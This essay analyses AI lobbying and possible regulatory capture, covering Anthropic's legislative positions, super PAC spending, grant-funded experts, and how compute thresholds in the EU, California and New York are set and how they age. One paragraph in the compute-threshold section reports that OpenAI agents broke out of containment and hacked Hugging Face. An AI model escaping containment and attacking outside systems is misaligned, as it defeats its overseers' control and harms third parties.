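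The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without such hedging. That law makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published a framework, so it had to change little to comply. This might suggest a motive that a former congressional staffer described in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. The staffer said large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which spares them new spending and forces competitors to match them.

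That fits Anthropic's warmer support for SB 53, but not the cruder accusation that Anthropic wants the heaviest regulation it can get. SB 1047 would have served that purpose better, and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken it.

By 2026 Anthropic had decided that transparency was no longer enough. It called for independent evaluation, civil penalties and eventually a way for governments to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026). In the same announcement, it asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against rivals who train their models on the outputs of American ones. Both measures would hurt Chinese competitors, and the safety case for them is hard to separate from the commercial one.

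The announcement also disclosed a second $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to three super PACs. Anthropic had given the first $20 million in February. It barred the nonprofit from using either gift to influence the election of any candidate.

A restriction like this may change less than it seems to. Suppose a group has $80 million and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If a donor replaces $40 million of the group's general funds with $40 million for education only, the group can carry out the same plan. The restriction has an effect only if the gift exceeds what the group would have spent on education anyway. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Amodei also gave $1 million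 of his own money to Public First, with no such restriction reported, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

### The leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. The draft would also override some state laws.

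Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and that it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. To Hashim, the draft read as though Anthropic's business interests had won.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft turned published ideas into legislative language for offices that had asked for it. He said that the damage threshold came from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of a power to halt models. He also said that some members of Congress would not vote for any bill that left state rules untouched, and promised clearer limits on which state laws the bill would override. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who wants strong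 rules, quoted this defence at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejected most of it. Mowshowitz thought a government must be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

Cimino's explanation is plausible, since lobbyists routinely ask for what they think can pass. But accepting a weaker rule makes sense only if the stronger one is unlikely to pass. Anthropic's critics thought its chances were improving, because the FRONTIER Act had been proposed and the public was increasingly hostile to AI. Anthropic is also the developer best known for wanting regulation, so its opening offer could set the upper limit on what passes, because few legislators will demand stricter rules than the strictest any company in the industry supports.

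### Is pacing a cartel?

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for developers to slow the development of the most capable models. He wrote that coordinating a slowdown would need a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would not wait for a waiver. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between the major developers.

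Critics on the right and the left suspected a scheme. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down voluntarily and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He favored using product liability to discipline developers and opposed a system of government approvals. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative commentary in The Patriot Post, accused developers of seeking to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, although Hanley and Rao thought safety talks could go ahead in another form.

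A slowdown can help or hurt the company that proposes it, depending on who else has to slow down. Suppose one developer is six months of work ahead of an imitator. If only the leader drops to half speed, the imitator catches up in a year. If both drop to half speed, the imitator needs a year to reach the leader's current position, and the leader can sell its current model for longer before paying to train the next.

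Sacks's demand is therefore a reasonable test of sincerity, since slowing down alone would hurt a company's business. But failing the test proves little, because an honest leader who feared being overtaken by a less careful rival would also refuse. Sincere and scheming companies are about equally likely to request a joint slowdown, so the request should barely change an observer's estimate of a company's sincerity. The terms of the slowdown would be better evidence, because a cartel would have trouble operating under an agreement that covered only the training of new models, let outsiders monitor compliance and kept the companies from discussing prices.

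Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies made an illegal agreement and that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's about the waiver (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Cartels usually keep their agreements secret, but an agreement announced publicly can still be illegal. If the case survives long enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, it could reveal what executives said to each other in private, as lawsuits against tobacco companies did.

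Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects that "capture" is the wrong word because big business created these rules and so had no need to seize them. His complaint resembles Stigler's view that industries generally acquire their regulation, but it still needs evidence that the resulting rule serves the public badly.

### Leading the Future and the case for one light standard

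Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bloomberg Government reported that the Brockmans also gave $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump. Investors in AI companies would benefit directly if those companies spent less on compliance and released products sooner.

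The network has an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, for running policy advertisements, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Common Dreams reports that it opposes state-level rules and has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would override them.

Its main argument is that companies cannot sensibly comply with dozens of different state laws. This is a real problem. If ten states each require a slightly different safety report, a developer may write ten reports without making its model any safer. Anthropic also prefers federal rules, and its leaked bill would have overridden some state laws. The two sides disagree mostly about how strong a federal standard must be before it replaces state laws, since a weak one would end the confusion but also remove much of the protection.

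The networks' largest fight was over a New York primary. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. An early advertisement against him, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), said such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork". Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so it is hard to say which network got what it wanted.

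Super PAC money had little obvious effect in November either. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost, as did most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge takes this as a sign that the industry knew voters had turned against it. Another possible explanation, based on Hall and Deardorff's theory, is that money spent on a safe seat helps a friendly legislator who is certain to be in office to draft amendments.

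Election results also can't show whether the spending frightened anyone. If a legislator drops a bill after seeing $8 million spent on someone else's race, that decision won't appear in campaign records.

### Experts who live on grants

The third group includes academics, think tanks and fellowships that place technical staff in government. Its largest funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an Open Philanthropy grantee, was paying fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies.

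Some of these funders have close ties to the AI developer Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined the company. A critic can fairly ask whether a think tank with this funding would criticise Anthropic.

The members of this group also stand to gain if legislators take AI risk seriously, because there will be more grants to study it and more jobs for people who understand it. The seismologists who argued about test bans were in the same position.

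Philanthropic fellowships may not influence Congress in the direction critics expect. A former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study thought that extra technical expertise in an office sometimes made extreme regulation less likely. But the staffer was talking about technical staff in general, including those companies fund, so this only hints at the effect of philanthropic fellowships.

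Nonprofits that want regulation can also exaggerate. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. By then, the pro-regulation group Public First Action had raised over $80 million, and its network had outspent Leading the Future in the year's most expensive election race involving AI. Steinhauser's claim would have been closer to the truth if he had been describing lobbying in general. More than one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI, mostly for corporate interests, according to a Public Citizen count reported by Sludge (2026), though some of those companies want more oversight.

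### Two opposite charges of capture

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, warnings about catastrophe frighten legislators into passing rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Andreessen had made a similar argument in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. Using Yandle's terms, he called people who were sincerely worried the Baptists and executives who wanted protection from competitors the bootleggers.

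Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them, and that SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its main requirements. The first point is weaker, because a company can sell to thousands of startups and still welcome a rule that stops a few of them from becoming rivals. Anyone can check the second point in the text of the law.

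The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in AI companies, and Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture accusations that serve the accuser, and cite Andreessen and Altman as examples.

The opposite charge is that industry captures policy by keeping it weak, which Carpenter and Moss would call corrosive capture. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews worried more about this kind of capture, fearing weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured yet. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10.

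These interviews took place in January and February 2024, and some of the reasoning is now dated. One expert thought developers were not trying to build barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully, which is no longer a safe assumption. Another said that barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model cost a billion dollars. That still seems right for companies trying to match the leaders from scratch, but less so for those that adapt existing models. The sample was small, and none of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The lead author held a fellowship at RAND, a research institute that has received Open Philanthropy money, so the study comes partly from the third group.

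Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in a 2025 paper, *Anti-Regulatory AI*, that technical claims about safety can help AI companies avoid regulation by steering officials towards voluntary standards that favour them. If they are right, Sacks is correct that safety talk can benefit these companies but wrong about how, because it could leave them with fewer binding duties.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and colleagues compared calls for more evidence before regulating AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' use of the same demand. They proposed starting with rules that produce evidence, such as reporting duties. Outsiders can use responses to such proposals to judge whether a call for more evidence is sincere. Someone who sincerely wants more evidence should welcome a law that makes developers report incidents, or at least propose a better way to collect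 the same information. Someone who opposes a state version of that law may still be acting in good faith if they support an equivalent federal one.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 patterns as signs of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and attempts to get round existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws.

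The list is useful for deciding where to investigate, but it is a much weaker measure of capture, because companies that say regulation stifles innovation are sometimes right, and because news coverage favours conflict. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, each of the 249 cases would still need evidence of intent and of harm to the public to count as capture.

### What companies submit to regulators

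Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked at information capture more directly in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments and mass campaigns. They then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against comments they had labelled by hand.

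In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses were therefore not overwhelming officials with references, and Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

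That conclusion is somewhat too reassuring. Wagner worried about the total volume that regulators have to read, which a comparison of comments of equal length leaves out. Businesses also submitted more comments than any other type of organisation, 709 of the 2,664. And companies can do most of their persuading in private meetings, which citation counts don't cover.

About 56% of commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, and after statistical adjustment no type of organisation did so reliably more than another. But just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An official who wants to guard against one-sided evidence would do better to watch these few organisations than to distrust a whole sector.

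Even this count probably understates how often businesses cited their own work. They mostly cited websites, and Tran and colleagues could identify an author's employer less reliably for websites than for research articles. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. Early publication is normal and often useful in such a fast-moving field, but it leaves regulators with less independent checking to rely on.

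Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as honest brokers because the groups cited many kinds of sources. But a group can cite varied sources in favour of a single option, and the data do not record which policies the groups supported, so the evidence does not justify that description.

### The first five tests

The last two of the seven tests concern the text of a rule and the means of correcting it, so they apply to particular laws. The first five can be put to the lobbyists themselves:

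| Test | Anthropic | Leading the Future and its donors | Grant-funded experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private and public statements agree | Partly: the draft bill was weaker than the public proposals. Internal files are closed | Unknown: internal files are closed | Unknown: internal files are closed |
| 2. Claims can fail, and advocates revise them both ways | Some claims are checkable. No clear case of a risk estimate revised downwards | The cost of a patchwork is measurable. No clear case of revision | Mixed, with at least one good example |
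| 3. The rule costs them more than their rivals | Depends on the rival | No: lighter rules save them money | No: they would not pay for compliance |
| 4. They disclose funding and ties | Good on its own gifts, weaker on the network it funds | Good on super PAC donors, weaker on the nonprofit | Good on large grants, weaker on personal ties |
| 5. Experts without the same stake agree | On the danger, some do. On the draft bill, many allies did not | On light rules, many do not | Divided |

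The first row matters most but contains the least evidence. The leaked bill shows Anthropic asking for less in private than in public, but it does not show the company publicly denying a danger it privately accepted, or the reverse. It looks more like an opening position in a negotiation than a tobacco-industry memo. Similarly, Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. Wei and colleagues say that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

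The best example for the second test comes from RAND. In January 2024 it published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks with and without the help of language models. The models of the time made no statistically significant difference to the plans, though the experiment didn't show whether later models would. RAND published this result even though it was inconvenient for people warning about AI and bioweapons, much as the National Academy of Sciences had published its low estimates of ozone loss.

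Anthropic's result on the third test depends on which competitor it is compared with. Strict testing rules would probably burden it more than Google, which can spread the cost over a far larger business, but less than a smaller company about to train its first very large model. Its support for such rules is therefore at most modest evidence of good faith. Its support for export controls isn't evidence of good faith, since those would mostly burden Chinese developers.

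Disclosure is patchy in both election networks. Super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits such as Public First Action and Build American AI generally do not, and Anthropic's gifts are known because the company announced them. The names on the advertisements are even less informative. The Texas Tribune (2026) found AI-linked groups called Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, both in Public First's network, and advertisements that never mentioned AI. Leading the Future's Republican arm is called American Mission. Voters who saw either side's advertisements would have had little chance of working out who paid for them, or why.

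Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who do not run companies that sell it, believe the technology could cause a catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, thinks these fears are greatly exaggerated. Experts with less at stake than the developers are therefore divided about the danger, so an outsider cannot dismiss the warning as a sales pitch or treat it as settled.

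Some safety advocates described themselves as "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, and the company agreed to rewrite part of it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Advocates speaking for Anthropic would have praised the draft or kept quiet, so the backlash is good evidence that these critics are independent of the company. It is weaker evidence about the grantees who stayed silent.

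## Compute thresholds: does the number follow the risk?

A law about the most powerful AI models has to specify which models it covers. Legislators in Europe and the United States have mostly relied on a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. Lobbyists have fought over this threshold because it determines who has to comply.

### Counting operations

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable values called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Engineers usually estimate it with a short formula:

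C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

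6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but well below the threshold of 10²⁶ that American states have used. European law presumes that a model trained with this much compute poses a systemic risk, while California law doesn't classify it as a frontier model.

Some newer models, known as "mixture of experts" models, use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. Training a trillion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens would take 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it used every parameter for each token, but 1.2 × 10²⁵ if it used an eighth of them. The formula also leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. Outsiders often know neither N nor D, so they infer compute from indirect signs,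 much as seismologists inferred the yield of Soviet bombs.

### Where the two numbers came from

The American threshold dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critical survey of such rules by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, says the drafters meant both numbers to be temporary. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already borrowed the larger number.

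The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, in 2021, had no compute threshold, and legislators added one later. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The Commission explains the threshold by saying that the abilities of models above it are "not yet well enough understood". The threshold was still 10²⁵ when Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn surveyed the rules in 2026.

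The US Treasury used another set of thresholds in its rule on American investment in Chinese technology, which took effect in January 2025. The rule requires investors to report certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10²³ operations and bans some deals above 10²⁵, or above 10²⁴ if the data is mainly biological. The federal government has therefore set general thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand, depending on the purpose.

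California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, objecting that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report favoured compute over other measures based on a model's cost, but advised legislators to combine it with other measures and to allow for changes to both the number and the measure itself. It was less favourable to thresholds based on the developer's size.

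SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a condition based on the developer's size. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". Only large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The others must publish a short report on each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

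New York took longer to settle on a similar rule. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The amended version, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

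| Rule | Compute line (operations) | Financial condition |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | None |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, open to challenge | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 10²⁶, or distillation from such a model | Compute cost above $100 million, or $5 million for a distilled model |
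| RAISE Act, amended | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million |

The financial conditions cover different companies, though they look similar. A start-up that has raised billions from investors and spent $300 million on one training run, but has no revenue yet, would have met New York's original test. It would escape the main duties under a revenue test, even though its model might be as dangerous as any Google has trained.

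### Why legislators like compute

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, because it has to reserve the chips, but it cannot yet test the model's abilities. The EU makes use of this early estimate by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold.

The amount of compute used to train a model is also fairly hard to dispute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who dislike compute thresholds, accept that a law covering only some models needs clear criteria, since a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers unsure whether they had to comply. They practise at Cravath, a law firm that advises companies on AI, so their clients have an interest in both clarity and light rules, though a regulator would want clarity too.

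The compute threshold also spares people who are very unlikely to build a dangerous model. A university group with a few dozen chips can't reach 10²⁶ operations by accident, and it can tell without legal advice that it falls below the threshold. This argument was stronger when every advanced model required an enormous training run.

### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the time it takes for the required compute to fall tenfold is:

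log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years

An ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A legislator who set the threshold at 10²⁶ to cover that ability would then have to lower it to 10²⁵ to keep covering it.

The rate is uncertain, and some estimates imply a much slower decay. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

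| Years from now | Compute needed if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Compute needed if it improves 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The lower rate probably understates progress at the frontier. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. But a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute will get less out of a method that helps only in huge runs, so the threshold goes out of date more slowly for imitators. Even at the lower rate, a threshold set in 2023 would be badly out of date by the end of the decade.

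Whether the compute threshold should fall depends on its purpose. If legislators want to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If they want to burden only the handful of companies at the frontier, it should rise as those companies spend more. In the AI debate, one side complains that a fixed threshold will soon miss dangerous models, and the other that it will soon cover half the industry. Both complaints can be right, because the two sides want the threshold to serve different purposes.

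Developers may also keep training compute just below the threshold. Suppose a company plans a model with 600 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, which would take 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations. Cutting the data to 27.5 trillion tokens brings the total to 9.9 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold. The company uses about 8% less compute, and it would make up for that in under three weeks if efficiency improved sixfold a year.

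Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that this would leave models undertrained and so more prone to errors. That seems unlikely for a cut of 8%, and a company in close competition would hardly accept a much worse model to avoid publishing a report. The incentive would matter more under a law with expensive duties.

### Most Claude models were under the line

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the clearest evidence yet that the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic later clarified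 that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training.

Most of SB 53's duties for frontier models don't apply to a Claude model below the compute threshold. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and its safety framework doesn't have to cover it. If the model causes a critical safety incident, the law encourages but does not require Anthropic to tell the state. Anthropic may do all of this anyway, but California could not penalise it for stopping.

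Anthropic itself is not exempt if it has trained or begun to train at least one model above the threshold, and it probably has. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, thinks the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, all the law's duties would apply to those models.

Developers also have to count compute cumulatively. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later improves it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the improved version is a frontier model. If the company instead uses the original model's outputs to train a separate model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, California counts only the second model's own training. New York's original text would have covered a distilled model if the original model exceeded the threshold and the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million.

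The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a Claude model that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's systemic-risk rules but not under California's main ones. Kaplan also wrote that many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶ operations. A model below 10²⁵ would fall outside the EU's presumption too.

The disclosure also affects some proposals for international agreements, which rely on governments monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. The LessWrong post called the news "really bad" for such proposals, because a smaller cluster is easier to hide. Nesov, a commenter, replied that much depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and recent methods are three times as efficient, a copy would still need 10²⁶. These numbers are guesses, but Nesov is right that a low figure for most models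 doesn't show that the most dangerous ones need little compute.

### Who pays for the line?

The third of the seven tests compares the rule's cost to its advocates with its cost to their rivals. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, while 10²⁵ cost about $14 million. At those prices, the American threshold of 10²⁶ exempts nearly every start-up, but the European threshold of 10²⁵ doesn't.

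SB 53 is a poor way to keep newcomers out. The law does not apply to a start-up until it spends more than $100 million on a single model, and the start-up's duties are light until its revenue passes $500 million. The main costs fall on Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, and on its largest American competitors. Companies with efficient methods pay less, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Anthropic is one of them.

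There is little evidence that Anthropic backed a threshold it expected most of its models to stay under, though it could have done so, since it knew its own compute and legislators did not. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10²⁶ "an acceptable starting point" and warned that the law might miss some powerful models. The federal bill it drafted in 2026 set the threshold at 10²⁵, which would cover more of its own products. The gap in California's law is publicly known because Anthropic published the figure without being required to.

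The draft federal bill raises the usual suspicion that new rules will burden newcomers. David Sacks warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks has a point about the arithmetic, since many start-ups can find $14 million and more will cross the threshold as chips get cheaper.

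But an honest safety advocate would also ask for a lower threshold after seeing how fast efficiency improves. An incumbent trying to burden small rivals and an expert trying to keep up with the risk could both choose 10²⁵, so the number alone is weak evidence for or against capture. How each side responds to a revenue condition that exempts start-ups would be more informative. An incumbent that wanted to hurt start-ups would resist the condition, and a critic who cared only about start-ups would drop the objection once it was added. Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, so others can at least hold him to that position.

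Opponents of SB 53 also had something to gain from changing who was covered. Legislators raised the bill's revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million, which saved money for every company with revenue between those figures. They also dropped the models below the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists both among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

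One opponent, the trade group Chamber of Progress, called the compute line "an arbitrary proxy for capability and risk" because some small models might be dangerous. That criticism is accurate, but a group that took it seriously should want the law to cover dangerous small models. It could reasonably prefer a rule based on uses or abilities instead. If it offers no such rule, its complaint is only an argument for regulating fewer companies.

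### Was the number derived from a risk?

Nobody seems to have calculated either threshold from an estimate of danger. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the EU and the American government chose different thresholds without explaining their reasoning. Both are round powers of ten, as one would expect if their drafters wanted a number within or slightly above the range of compute used to train the largest models of 2023.

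The 85% cut in CFCs, by contrast, followed from how fast natural processes remove them from the air. To derive a compute threshold in the same way, an official would need to know how much compute gives a model a specific ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, and how much harm would result. No one knew these relationships in 2023, and they would have changed within months.

The drafters considered risk to some extent. The lower thresholds for biological data reflect a judgement that a small model trained on genetic sequences could be more dangerous than a chatbot of the same size. California's legislators also admitted the limits of their approach in SB 53. One of the findings quoted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

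The choice of compute threshold also matters less than critics sometimes assume, because other clauses can exempt a dangerous event. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of containment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law, losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack that injures nobody would generally fall outside that category even if the model had used 10²⁷ operations, so lowering the compute threshold would not close this gap. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm, also in response to opponents.

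### Other ways to draw a line

Developers have proposed measuring models more directly. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies pace their work using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Better models have lower loss, so each company would agree not to go below a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better data and designs, so a limit based on it would not become outdated in the same way.

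Kaplan objects that loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Comparisons between companies are rough because they measure loss on different data, but the three Sonnet models came from one company and show that a limit on loss would miss much of the progress. Such a limit might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries risks of its own.

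Compute is a cruder measure than loss, but it does better on this point because loss misses improvements made in later training. California counts the operations a developer spends on reinforcement learning, so shifting effort there from pretraining doesn't take a model out of the law. Compute still misses improvements in method. Legislators who want to know what a finished model can do need someone to test it, but the results come too late to decide whether the developer should have given notice before training.

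One practical compromise is to require developers above a compute threshold to report their plans and test results, and to impose stricter duties only on the basis of those results. Setting the threshold somewhat wrong would then do less damage, since the developer of a harmless model above it would only have to file some paperwork. The system would still miss a dangerous model below the threshold unless officials could add it by name, as the European Commission can.

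### Who can change the number?

Each new version of California's rule made the threshold harder to update. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, and the original definition would have applied if the agency failed to act, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an early version of SB 53 that let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions once a year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them.

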